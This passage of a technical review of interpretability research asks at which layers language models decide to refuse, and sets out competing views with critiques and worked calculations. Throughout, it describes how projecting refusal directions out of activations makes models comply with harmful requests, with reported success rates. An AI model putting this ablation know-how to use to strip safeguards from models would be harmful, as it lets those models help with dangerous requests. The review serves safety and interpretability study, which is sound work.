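The late layers could also produce the same geometry by adding a component for the next word. The last token of the prompt is followed by the first word of the reply, which usually differs between harmful and harmless prompts, while the last token of the instruction is followed by formatting, which is the same for both. The added component would therefore rotate the refusal direction and hardly affect the harmfulness direction, so the cosine between them would fall even if the model had formed no new concept of refusing. The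 reply directions don't exclude this explanation, because refusals and harmful replies also use different words throughout their first 32 tokens.

### Differences between model families

If late encoding were a general fact about language models, it should appear in families other than Llama. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, compared six small models from three families. At each layer they compressed the activations to a few dimensions and measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separated, using the generalised discrimination value. For two sets of prompts it is

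$$\text{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\frac{\bar d_{+} + \bar d_{-}}{2} - \bar d_{\pm}\right].$$

Here $\bar d_{+}$ and $\bar d_{-}$ are the average distances between prompts within each set, $\bar d_{\pm}$ is the average distance between prompts from different sets, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Hildebrandt and colleagues first rescale every dimension to the same spread. A value of 0 means the sets overlap completely, and −1 means they separate very strongly.

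The study used three methods to compress the activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which activations vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP can bend the space to keep similar prompts close together. The table gives the layer with the best separation under each method, with its relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 12 (0.75) | 9 (0.56) | 16 (1.00) |
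| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 24 (0.86) | 11 (0.39) | 15 (0.54) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | 1 (0.04) | 5 (0.21) | 5 (0.21) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 | 4 (0.14) | 2 (0.07) | 18 (0.64) |
| Bloom-560M | 24 | 5 (0.21) | 23 (0.96) | 22 (0.92) |
| Bloom-3B | 30 | 6 (0.20) | 28 (0.93) | 25 (0.83) |

Of the three methods, PCA is the closest to a concept direction. Under PCA, the Llama models behave as the late-layer view predicts: harmful and harmless prompts are mixed in the early layers and gradually separate. The Qwen2 models separate them best within the first four layers. The Bloom models separate them best at the fifth or sixth layer, after which the separation weakens. The other two methods often give very different best layers for the same model. Their results are harder to interpret because they preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, and the score is calculated from distances.

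Hildebrandt and colleagues labelled the prompts by harmfulness, not by whether the model refused them. A defender of the late-layer view could therefore argue that the early peaks in Qwen2 reflect vocabulary, since harmful prompts contain different words from harmless ones and a model can represent those words at layer 1 before it has computed whether to refuse. But if this rules out the early peaks in Qwen2 as evidence about refusal, it also rules out the late peaks in Llama, which were measured with the same labels.

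Chua and colleagues' results also vary between model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions start out similar and gradually diverge. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stays between about 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network. It rises modestly around layers 13 to 19 and more sharply at layer 28, the last layer, so the directions become more alike at the end. Across five families, Llama and Gemma show the cleanest separation on prompts. Chua and colleagues place Qwen with Mistral among the more entangled models, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's low cosine similarities. Gradual divergence is well supported for Llama, but not for language models in general.

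### From readable to decided

These studies locate the layers where refusal, or something closely tied to it, is most readable. The late-layer view depends on the further inference that refusal is also decided in those layers.

A serious argument for this view is that later layers also have to read the residual stream, and the first operations they apply to it are largely linear, much like projecting onto a direction. If refusal can't be read linearly at layer 20, layer 21 would have trouble using it. On this reasoning, the rest of the model can act on a behaviour only from roughly the layer where it becomes readable, so the response is hardly settled before then.

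This argument is about where a behaviour *becomes* readable, however, and a peak can come much later. Let $y$ be how strongly the model will refuse a prompt, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the projection at some layer is

$$p = a\,y + n,$$

where $a$ is the strength of the signal and $n$ is unrelated variation, also with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between $p$ and $y$ is then

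$$r = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + 1}}.$$

If the model has fixed $y$ by layer 15 with $a = 1$, the correlation there is 0.71. If later layers only strengthen the signal, so that $a = 1.5$ at layer 42, the correlation rises to 0.83. That is almost exactly the peak that García-Ferrero and colleagues report, even though layers 16 to 42 did not change $y$ in this example.

Another difficulty is that their model reasons in writing before it answers, so the final answer depends on many more passes through all 48 layers. Information that first appears at layer 42 of the last prompt token can influence later tokens only through the few remaining layers or through the words the model writes next. Activations at layer 42 may therefore correlate strongly with refusal without causing it.

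It is disputed whether the layer where a behaviour is most readable is also the layer that decides it. A late layer can decide the response only if earlier layers haven't already determined it. A weak readout at an earlier layer doesn't show that the response was still undecided there, because the model may already represent it at another token or in a form that a single direction misses.

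## The view that the response is settled in the middle layers and worded in the late ones

A refusal may be easiest to detect in the late layers only because they preserve or strengthen a signal that earlier layers produced. Researchers who favour this explanation hold that the layers up to about the middle of the model determine whether it refuses or answers, and that the remaining layers carry this result forward and turn it into words.

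Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, describe refusal in three stages. The early-to-middle layers compute from the prompt whether to refuse. The middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across token positions. The later layers respond to the strength of that signal and, if it is strong, produce the text of a refusal. Lee and colleagues offer this as a rough picture and say that researchers still poorly understand how a model computes the refusal signal and translates it into text.

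### How an early decision produces similar late directions

Heatmaps of refusal directions often show a block of similar directions in the later layers. Such a block could arise even if layer 12 alone wrote the refusal signal. Suppose that layer 12 adds a vector $r$ of length 3 to the difference between refused and answered prompts, and that the layers before it add nothing. Each of the next 16 layers adds a difference $\delta_k$ of length 0.5 that has nothing to do with refusing. These differences are perpendicular to $r$ and to one another, which is a reasonable approximation in thousands of dimensions. The difference of means at layer 28 is then

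$$v_{28} = r + \sum_{k=13}^{28} \delta_k .$$

The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, so

$$\|v_{28}\|^2 = 3^2 + 16 \times 0.5^2 = 13.$$

Since $r \cdot v_{28} = 9$, the cosine similarity between the directions at layers 12 and 28 is

$$\frac{9}{3\sqrt{13}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.83.$$

The 16 later differences have a combined length of only 2, because they point in unrelated directions. For any two layers from 12 onwards, the cosine is the length of the earlier vector divided by the length of the later one. It is 0.92 between layers 20 and 28 and 0.99 between layers 27 and 28. A heatmap would therefore show a block of values of at least 0.83 from layer 12 to layer 28, although no layer after layer 12 contributed to the refusal.

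If layers 1 to 11 also add unrelated differences of length 0.5, the cosine between layers 11 and 12 is only 0.48. The block then has a sharp edge at layer 12, which in this example is where the refusal signal entered the residual stream.

The same block is compatible with the response being settled later. Suppose that layer 20 adds a perpendicular vector of length 1.5 instead of 0.5, and that later layers use only this vector to produce a refusal. The cosine between layers 19 and 20 would still be 0.91. The heatmap would show only a slight dip at the layer that determined the response, because cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest component, whether or not later layers use it.

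### Which layers supply effective refusal directions

Much of the evidence for the middle layers goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute candidate directions at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction. They then chose one direction per model, based on how it affected the model's responses to separate prompts. In every model, the chosen direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. The table gives the relative depth of the layer each direction came from.

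| Family | Relative depth of the chosen direction, by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.63 (1.8B), 0.53 (7B), 0.58 (14B), 0.78 (72B) |
| Yi | 0.63 (6B), 0.62 (34B) |
| Gemma | 0.56 (2B), 0.50 (7B) |
| Llama 2 | 0.44 (7B), 0.65 (13B), 0.26 (70B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.38 (8B), 0.31 (70B) |

The median is 0.56, and only Qwen 72B's direction comes from the last third of the layers. However, the selection excluded every direction from the last fifth of the layers, a rule that COSMIC later copied. Directions from those layers can be close to the ones that produce particular words. For instance, blocking the word "I" would stop a model from writing "I cannot" without affecting any abstract signal to refuse.

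This rule makes sense in a search for an abstract refusal direction, but it excludes the last fifth of each model's layers, which is three-fifths of the last third. The result shows that directions between relative depths of about 0.67 and 0.8 seldom beat earlier ones. It gives no evidence about the excluded layers, where an effective direction might represent either a word or a decision.

The table also lists the layers the directions were taken from, which may not be the layers where they have their effect. Arditi and colleagues projected a direction out at every layer. In the calculation above, removing $r$ everywhere would also remove $9/13$, or 69%, of the squared length of the late vector $v_{28}$. A drop in refusals therefore can't show whether refusal depended on the direction in the middle layers or the late ones.

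Adding the direction is more informative, because Arditi and colleagues did this at a single layer. In Llama-3 8B, adding it at a relative depth of 0.38 still made the model refuse harmless requests, so the response was not irreversibly settled before that point. It could have remained changeable for many more layers.

### Three models with different heatmaps

A forum study, *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs*, compared heatmaps of refusal directions with the effects of projecting those directions out. To reduce differences in subject, it used pairs of synthetic prompts that were as similar as possible except in intent. One pair contrasted causing an allergic reaction through a meal with safely feeding someone who has allergies. Another language model judged whether the replies complied.

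In Qwen-1.8B, which has 24 layers, the refusal directions become similar to one another from about layer 14. The most effective one comes from layer 15, and projecting it out gave a compliance score of about 91% on harmful prompts. Llama-3.2-1B has no such block of similar directions in its late layers, and each direction resembles only those of nearby layers. Projecting out its best single direction, from layer 9 of 16, gave a score of about 21%, or 25% in a later test with 500 prompts. Projecting out three directions together raised the score to 37%.

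Llama-3.1-8B has a large block of similar directions starting at about layer 15 of 32, but its most effective directions come from earlier layers. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, by the same author, reports compliance scores of 0.10 for the direction from layer 8, 0.80 for layer 9, 0.34 for layer 10, 0.57 for layer 11 and 0.30 for layer 12. The author concludes that cosine similarity "reflects stability, not decision power", and that early layers determine whether the model refuses while later layers propagate the result.

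The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layers with the most similar directions did not supply the most effective ones, so similarity was a poor guide to causal effect. The evidence that the response is settled near layer 9 is weaker. The author projected each direction out of the whole residual stream, so layer 9 is only where the most effective direction came from. The scores also rise and fall between neighbouring layers by more than sampling error can explain, since that would be about 0.05 at most with 100 test prompts. If the response were settled at one depth, that would not obviously explain why the direction from layer 10 works less than half as well as the one from layer 9.

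The heatmap for Llama-3.1-8B also differs from the one in the calculation, where the layer that writes the refusal belongs to the late block. Here, layer 9 lies outside the late block. If refusal is settled at layer 9, the layers between 9 and 15 must substantially change the direction that represents it.

### One layer at a time in a multilingual model

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* provides a more direct test by adding a harm direction at one layer at a time. The 19-layer model had wrongly answered harmful requests in Indian languages. Adding the direction throughout the reply restored refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. A random vector of the same size restored it in about 13% of cases. The study places the decision at around layers 11 and 12, a relative depth of about 0.6.

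The vector was added at the same strength setting at every layer, but activations generally grow with depth, so it may have been a relatively smaller change at layer 14 than at layer 8. This could explain part of the drop. A later intervention also affects fewer of the model's layers, so tests of this kind tend to favour the middle of a model.

The same study compared the harm direction with a second direction, the difference between replies that refused and replies that complied. The length of this second direction grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to a peak of 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. Adding the second direction produced a refusal in at most one of five attempts, even though it clearly distinguished refusals from other replies.

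Five attempts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast is what we'd expect if the late layers mainly put into words a response that earlier layers have determined. The cosine is small because the late layers produce a different direction in response to the harm direction, rather than carrying it forward unchanged. We would miss this connection if we looked only for a direction that persists across layers.

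### What happens before the middle layers

If the middle layers contain the result of a decision, earlier computations must produce it. Lee and colleagues looked for these computations in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They took the refusal direction $\hat r$ at layer 15 and calculated the gradient

$$g = \nabla_{h_5}\left(\hat r \cdot h_{15}\right),$$

where $h_{15}$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt and $h_5$ is an activation at layer 5. A small change at layer 5 along $g$ raises the later refusal projection as quickly as possible. To interpret $g$, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, most of them inactive at any one time.

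They tried this on three harmless requests that the model normally answered. For a request to develop a strategy for hugging someone, the leading features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Adding the sexual-content feature at layer 5 made the model refuse to generate sexually explicit material. For a question about testing a new bacterium, a feature for infectious disease produced a refusal that mentioned a dangerous pathogen. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, a feature for scams made the model refuse to help with fraud.

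These results show that concepts at a relative depth of about 0.2 can affect the refusal direction at 0.58. For the hugging prompt, randomly chosen features changed the refusal projection less than the leading features. However, Lee and colleagues chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the three prompts to lie near the border between refusal and compliance. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi called the prompts "very cherry-picked" and said the method doesn't give very interpretable features for prompts far from that border.

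The experiment also qualifies the idea that late layers supply the wording. In a discussion of the work, Arditi agreed that models often invent a justification after deciding to refuse, but pointed out that here the justification matched the feature added in the experiment. The reason for refusing can therefore enter the residual stream before the refusal direction does, and later layers may only put that reason into words. The infectious disease feature probably changed what the model took the request to be about, so its effect doesn't show that the model had decided on a response by layer 5.

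In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified a small run of neighbouring layers in the middle of several models as crucial for distinguishing malicious questions from normal ones. They called these safety layers. They first compared activations from different pairs of questions, then located the layers more precisely by scaling the parameters of candidate layers and measuring the model's tendency to reject harmless questions.

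Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals. Li and colleagues found that freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning preserved much of the model's safety, even though the other layers could still change. This suggests that the middle layers do something the late layers don't easily override. But freezing any layers limits what fine-tuning can change, so the result singles out the middle layers only if freezing them protects refusals better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

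The cosine comparison alone is less convincing. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats it using the last token's activation at each layer. In the lower layers, two normal questions are on average about as similar as a normal and a malicious question, but the two averages diverge in later layers. The paper concludes from this that the lower layers can't identify malicious content.

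In a chat prompt, though, the last token is usually the same piece of formatting whatever the user asked, so its starting vectors are identical and both curves must begin at the same value. As in Xu and colleagues' replacement experiment, the gap therefore shows when information from the question reaches that position. Earlier layers may already represent the content as malicious at other positions.

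### Two reasons for refusing

A model may refuse because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because an answer would be unsafe. If it first settles on refusing and only later works out how to explain the refusal, these two kinds of refusal should look similar in the middle layers and diverge later. Son and colleagues tested this with 213 groups of four prompts. One group asks for the phone number of

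- a character in an invented novel, which the model can't know,
- a named neighbour, which would violate the neighbour's privacy,
- the Library of Congress, which the model can answer, or
- the management office of the user's apartment building, which the model can also help with.

The researchers started with 600 candidate pairs of refused prompts. After checking quality and adding answerable versions, they kept only the groups in which all six models refused the two original prompts and answered the two added ones. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

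For each of two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. The cosine similarity between the two directions rises through the first half of each model, peaks at 0.70 to 0.79 between 25% and 50% of the way through the layers, and stays fairly high afterwards. In two newer models, the peaks were 0.72 and 0.78. They infer that refusal is settled first and the grounds for it are specified later.

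Similar wording in the prompts can't easily explain the result, because at every layer the activations for the two refused prompts are less similar than those for the two answerable prompts. But this doesn't rule out a shared difference in content. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts name an individual and both answerable ones name an institution, so the two directions could be similar because both partly distinguish individuals from institutions. The instructions for generating answerable prompts favoured public institutions on both sides, so this may affect other groups too. A second set of 125 matched groups, adapted from an existing safety benchmark, gave a peak of 0.76 in one model, which makes the result less likely to depend on one set of prompts.

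#### Evidence for a later, more specific stage

The two directions are similar but not interchangeable. At the peak layer, a classifier trained to distinguish unsafe requests from their answerable versions was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but one trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. This gap appears in the early layers and stays stable in later layers. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The knowledge classifier may also have learned to detect invented names, which would do little to help it recognise unsafe requests about real people.

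To find where the grounds for refusal become distinct, Son and colleagues took the final-layer knowledge direction and removed the component it shares with the safety direction (the bisector). They then projected both refusal directions from every layer onto the remainder. Both projections stay near zero for most of the network, but in the final layers the knowledge projection rises and the safety projection falls.

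This is weaker evidence of late specialisation than it may seem. The two specific parts are equal and opposite, so the projections must have opposite signs at the final layer if the directions differ at all. Projections at earlier layers may be small because the directions rotate from layer to layer. Son and colleagues partly addressed this concern by finding the same late divergence with reference directions from other layers. But they didn't normalise the projected directions, so the late gap could still be larger because activations grow overall. Classifiers could also partly distinguish the two kinds of refusal at every layer, though much less well than they distinguished refused prompts from answerable ones.

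The words associated with the final-layer directions are better evidence for this view. In the specially trained Llama model, the component the two directions share is associated with words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between them separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The final layers therefore contain information about how to phrase each kind of refusal.

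#### The test on generated replies

Son and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. As the three specially trained models processed answerable prompts, the researchers added each direction at the layer where the two were most similar, using random vectors as a control. Refusals increased most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. The researchers identified refusals by a set of stock phrases, so the test could miss less explicit ones.

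Son and colleagues then added only the part specific to one kind of refusal, in the first half of the model. In one matched pair of prompts, the knowledge-specific part made the replies refer more to missing information, and the safety-specific part made them refer more to safety. Although these examples come from a single pair, they show that the grounds for a refusal can influence its wording from the same depth as the shared refusal direction. This makes it less plausible that the model commits to refusing first and computes the reason only in the late layers.

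The test used only the peak layer, so it can't show that this layer has more influence than later ones. There is also an analysis of attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. In the specially trained Llama and Qwen models, the heads that contribute most to the shared direction lie at a relative depth of 0.80 or more, while in Gemma they lie between 0.12 and 0.60. This suggests that in Llama and Qwen, some late layers still reinforce the general refusal signal while others add the wording.

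### How much late layers affect the response

To compare depths directly, Khindkar and Povarova switched off features associated with harmful prompts at three of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. A second model rated each reply for compliance from 0 to 5 and classified it as a formal refusal, a deflection or neither. Before the intervention, every reply to the 20 harmful test prompts was a formal refusal.

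| Layer (relative depth) | Increase in compliance | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.21) | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 (0.48) | 0.85 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 (0.74) | 0.75 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The intervention had almost no effect at layer 9, which fits the view that the model hasn't yet formed a usable refusal signal there. The result at layer 31 fits less well. If that layer only put an existing decision into words, intervening there should have increased compliance much less than intervening at layer 20. But the two increases are similar, and their 95% intervals overlap almost entirely (0.30 to 1.50 for layer 20 and 0.15 to 1.50 for layer 31).

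The kinds of reply offer some support for the view that the middle layers settle the response and the late ones word it. At layer 20, most of the lost refusals became replies that neither refused nor deflected. At layer 31, more of them became deflections, and some replies changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous. But 25% and 10% of 20 prompts are five replies and two, so much of this interpretation rests on a difference of three replies.

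The features change with depth in a similar way. The leading ones at layer 9 concern step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concern apologies and safety warnings. Switching off the features at layer 31 raised compliance on questions about the system prompt by 0.65, compared with 0.05 at layer 20. Khindkar and Povarova take this as a sign that layer 31 represents the language of refusal in general.

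A change near the middle can also affect this language. In their experiment on questions about the system prompt, adding the harmful-prompt direction at layer 20 roughly quadrupled the rate of words about danger and illegality. One reply accounted for much of the average before the change, when five of the ten replies contained no such words, but all ten contained some afterwards. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the same kind of change at layer 12 of 26 raised the rate from 1.72 to 6.37 per 100 tokens.

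The word list includes phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than a new reason for refusing. Khindkar and Povarova computed each direction from only ten prompts per category. They also added the direction at layers 25, 28 and 31 of the larger model, but the text broke down at lower strengths than at layer 20. The experiment therefore doesn't fairly compare the middle and later layers.

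*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) gives stronger evidence against the idea that the response is settled by the middle layers. It finds that the middle layers mainly group prompts by task. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses differ only slightly from other prompts for the same task. In the late layers, many attention heads together commit the model to refusing, and almost none is a bottleneck on its own. Steering at layer 30 of a Llama model worked better than steering with one universal direction but less well than steering several middle and late layers together.

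The effect at layer 30 shows that the reply could still change very late, but the decision to refuse may already have been settled by then. A change so close to the output may mainly affect the first few words, which is the concern behind Arditi and colleagues' cut-off. Steering several layers worked better, which is harder to explain if the later ones only pass on a choice already made.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) looks for the components that contribute most to refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the MLP outputs it selects are in layers 1 to 6 and in layer 31, the final layer (counting from zero), with few in the middle. This pattern could arise if the early layers recognise harmful words and the late layers produce refusing words. The measure covers only the MLPs, so attention in the middle layers could still combine what the early layers detect into a decision.

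## The view that refusal has no single layer or direction

A third view is that refusal depends on several directions and several layers, so no single layer encodes it. The late-layer and middle-layer views both place refusal at one point in the model, and usually in one direction there. The third view combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that several directions at one layer can control refusal, and the second is that several layers contribute to it. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

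### Directions found by gradient search

The difference of means gives one direction for each layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effects instead. They started from a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it towards two conditions. Adding more of the direction should make refusal more likely, and projecting it out should stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

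In seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, these directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference of means, usually with smaller side effects. For example, projecting out the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a truthfulness test from 61.1 to 52.8, while projecting out the new direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of what the difference of means captures is therefore unnecessary for refusal. The search used the same layer as the difference of means, so the comparison provides little evidence about which layers matter.

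### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every direction in the cone

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

Any nonzero combination of the cone's basis directions meets the two conditions if none of the weights is negative. A negative weight would subtract a direction that promotes refusal. Tests of 256 random directions from each cone showed that cones of up to five dimensions control refusal in all the models. The least effective directions were weaker in cones with more dimensions, though less so in larger Qwen models.

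Such a cone contains perpendicular directions that both control refusal. However, a cone could also form around a single underlying direction. Suppose that only $d = (b_1 + \dots + b_N)/\sqrt{N}$ matters for refusal. For any unit vector $r = \sum \lambda_i b_i$ in the cone,

$$r \cdot d = \frac{\sum \lambda_i}{\sqrt{N}} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

because non-negative weights whose squares add up to 1 must themselves add up to at least 1. In five dimensions, every direction in the cone has a cosine of at least 0.45 with $d$. Adding any of them adds some of $d$, so the model could refuse each time even though it has only one refusal direction.

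Projecting out is a stricter test. Removing $r$ from a vector along $d$ leaves a fraction $1 - (r \cdot d)^2$ of its component along $d$, which is 80% at the edge of a five-dimensional cone. Removing only 20% would stop a refusal only if the prompt were already close to the threshold. Still, the single-direction explanation predicts that the edges of the cone work worst, and Wollschläger and colleagues observed that they tend to fail first.

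### How perpendicular directions interact

To test whether perpendicular directions work separately, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction $r$ perpendicular to the difference of means $v$. At a single layer, projecting out $v$ can't change how far an activation extends along $r$:

$$r \cdot \left(h - (v \cdot h)\,v\right) = r \cdot h - (v \cdot h)(r \cdot v) = r \cdot h .$$

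They ran the model on 128 harmful prompts and recorded the cosine between the last token's activation and each of the two directions, $r$ and $v$, at every layer. They then repeated each measurement with the other direction projected out. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out $r$ reduced the activation's cosine with $v$ in the later layers, and projecting out $v$ reduced its cosine with $r$.

This can happen because the layers in between read one direction and write along another. Suppose an activation is $(3, 1)$ and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, which gives $(3, 4)$. If we set the first coordinate to zero beforehand, the layer receives $(0, 1)$ and adds nothing. The second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 4 even though the two axes are perpendicular, because perpendicularity at one layer doesn't determine what later layers compute.

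*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced connections between layers in a Llama 8B model trained to refuse disguised harmful requests. The researchers split the change training made at each layer into perpendicular components. On one hand-written prompt, the largest component at layer 25 depended mainly on the largest one at layer 14, with a relevance score of 0.52. Another layer 14 component, which responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", counteracted the layer 25 component, with a score of −0.11. This is a single example, but it shows how one prominent late direction could combine several earlier signals.

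The number of components also changed with depth. One was enough to describe the effect of training in the first ten layers. When Pan and colleagues trained the model on example replies, the number peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer, but it kept rising when they trained the model on preferences between replies. The number of refusal directions in the late layers may therefore depend on how developers trained the model.

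### Representational independence

Since perpendicular directions can affect each other, Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer $\ell$ in the set,

$$\cos(h_\ell, \lambda) = \cos(h_\ell^{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, \mu) = \cos(h_\ell^{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

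Here $h_\ell^{-\mu}$ is the activation in a run with $\mu$ projected out at every layer. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears, even after many more layers.

They found several refusal directions that roughly met this condition relative to both the difference of means and one another. Projecting out each one reduced refusals far more than projecting out a random vector, though directions found later in the search worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out several together had a larger effect than projecting out fewer. Combining the differences of means from several layers did not increase the effect in this way, which suggests that they are largely the same signal at different depths.

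This is the best evidence for several refusal directions, but it doesn't show that there are several decisions. For example, a model might refuse when two signals add up to more than 1.5, and each signal might be 1. Removing either signal would stop the refusal without affecting the other, even though a single later step adds them and determines whether the model refuses. The search also enforced independence only over the first 90% of the layers, because enforcing it near the output would have constrained the model's words too much. The directions could still converge in the last tenth. Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

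### Counting dimensions

Several other studies have found more than one refusal direction without requiring the directions to be perpendicular. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, used a self-organising map, a grid of points that spreads out to cover the data. They fitted 16 points to one layer's activations on 4,000 harmful prompts, then subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from each point to get 16 directions. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen-14B, many of these directions are moderately or strongly aligned with one another.

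Subtracting the same average makes some alignment inevitable. Each direction is the difference of means $v$ plus a vector from the harmful average to one point on the map. In Llama-2-7B, Piras and colleagues report that the harmful and harmless averages are 8.82 apart and that harmful prompts lie 5.85 from their own average. If two points lay that far out in directions perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, the cosine between their refusal directions would still be

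$$\frac{8.82^2}{8.82^2 + 5.85^2} \approx 0.69.$$

High cosines are therefore weak evidence that the 16 directions express closely related aspects of refusal. The points may also differ because the prompts cover different subjects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that the cosines between pairs of them were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

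Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, took the differences between activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts at layer 14 of Llama-2-7B. In a version trained with disturbances added to its residual stream, the first two components explain 54% and 20% of the variance in these differences, compared with 49% and 5% in the ordinary chat model. The prominent second direction therefore results from the special training, and they describe the result as a more concentrated encoding. Although the training changed the directions, layer 14 was the most effective place to intervene in every version they tested.

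The number of refusal directions may also depend partly on how many ways refusals begin in the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) measures dimensionality in a one-billion-parameter model by stable rank, the total squared size of all components divided by the squared size of the largest. The table of first tokens in the training refusals has a stable rank of 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 5 if five first tokens are equally common. Training on more varied openings was associated with a higher stable rank in the activations, and projecting out one direction then had less effect.

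Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For harmful requests, one direction was enough to produce refusals or stop them, and adding more helped little. But different methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. One direction can therefore be sufficient without being the only one, which is compatible with a cone of refusal directions. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions built from refusing and compliant replies did not give reliable control. Projecting them out had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent.

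### One layer's direction or each layer's own

Evidence that refusal has no single layer comes from a July 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The author computed directions from 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts, then tested three interventions on 100 other harmful prompts. The first projected out layer 12's direction at all 32 layers. The second projected out each layer's own direction at that layer, and the third did the same but skipped layer 12.

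The model stopped refusing in 97%, 97% and 98% of cases respectively. The author concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. However, with only 100 prompts and all three results close to the maximum, the test could hardly have detected a difference. A score based on the model's logits, where lower values mean less tendency to refuse, was −3.67 when layer 12's direction was removed everywhere but about −1 in the other two conditions.

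Skipping layer 12 is also a weak test of whether that layer is necessary. Anything layer 12 writes to the residual stream is still there at layer 13, where the intervention removes a very similar direction. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, projecting out the second removes about 90% of the squared length of the first, so most of layer 12's signal would last for only one layer.

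The choice of layer 12 is uncertain. In *Refusal Structure Across Models*, the direction from layer 9 was far more effective than the one from layer 12 in the same model. The two studies used different prompts and scored replies differently, which may explain much of the difference in their results.

Removing one direction at every layer may not remove the information either. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation $(y, y)$, which stores the same value twice. If the first coordinate is projected out, a probe that reads that coordinate fails, but a new probe can read the second. In small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, new probes fitted after such a projection were as accurate as the original ones. In every pretrained model tested, the information was also most readable several layers after the layer where projecting out the probe's direction did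 the most damage.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in models that reason in writing, both the written reasoning and the residual stream carry signals to refuse. Steering the activations had less effect when the original reasoning stayed in place.

### What one early decision would leave behind

A defender of the middle-layer view can reply that refusal would also look redundant across layers if a single early layer produced it. If layer 12 alone wrote the refusal signal, later layers would still have similar refusal directions, as in the earlier calculation. Projecting the signal out at layer 20 might have little effect, because layers 13 to 19 would already have responded to it.

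We can test the two accounts by blocking the early signal and leaving the later layers alone. If the early signal alone determines refusal, the later signal should disappear and the model should answer. If later layers can produce refusal independently, they should restore it, since they still have access to information from the prompt.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test, but for another purpose. By default, they projected directions out only in the middle third of the layers. Removing one direction there was enough to stop refusals of harmful requests, so the final third did not restore them. This favours the view that late layers depend on an earlier signal, but it doesn't identify a single layer within the middle third.

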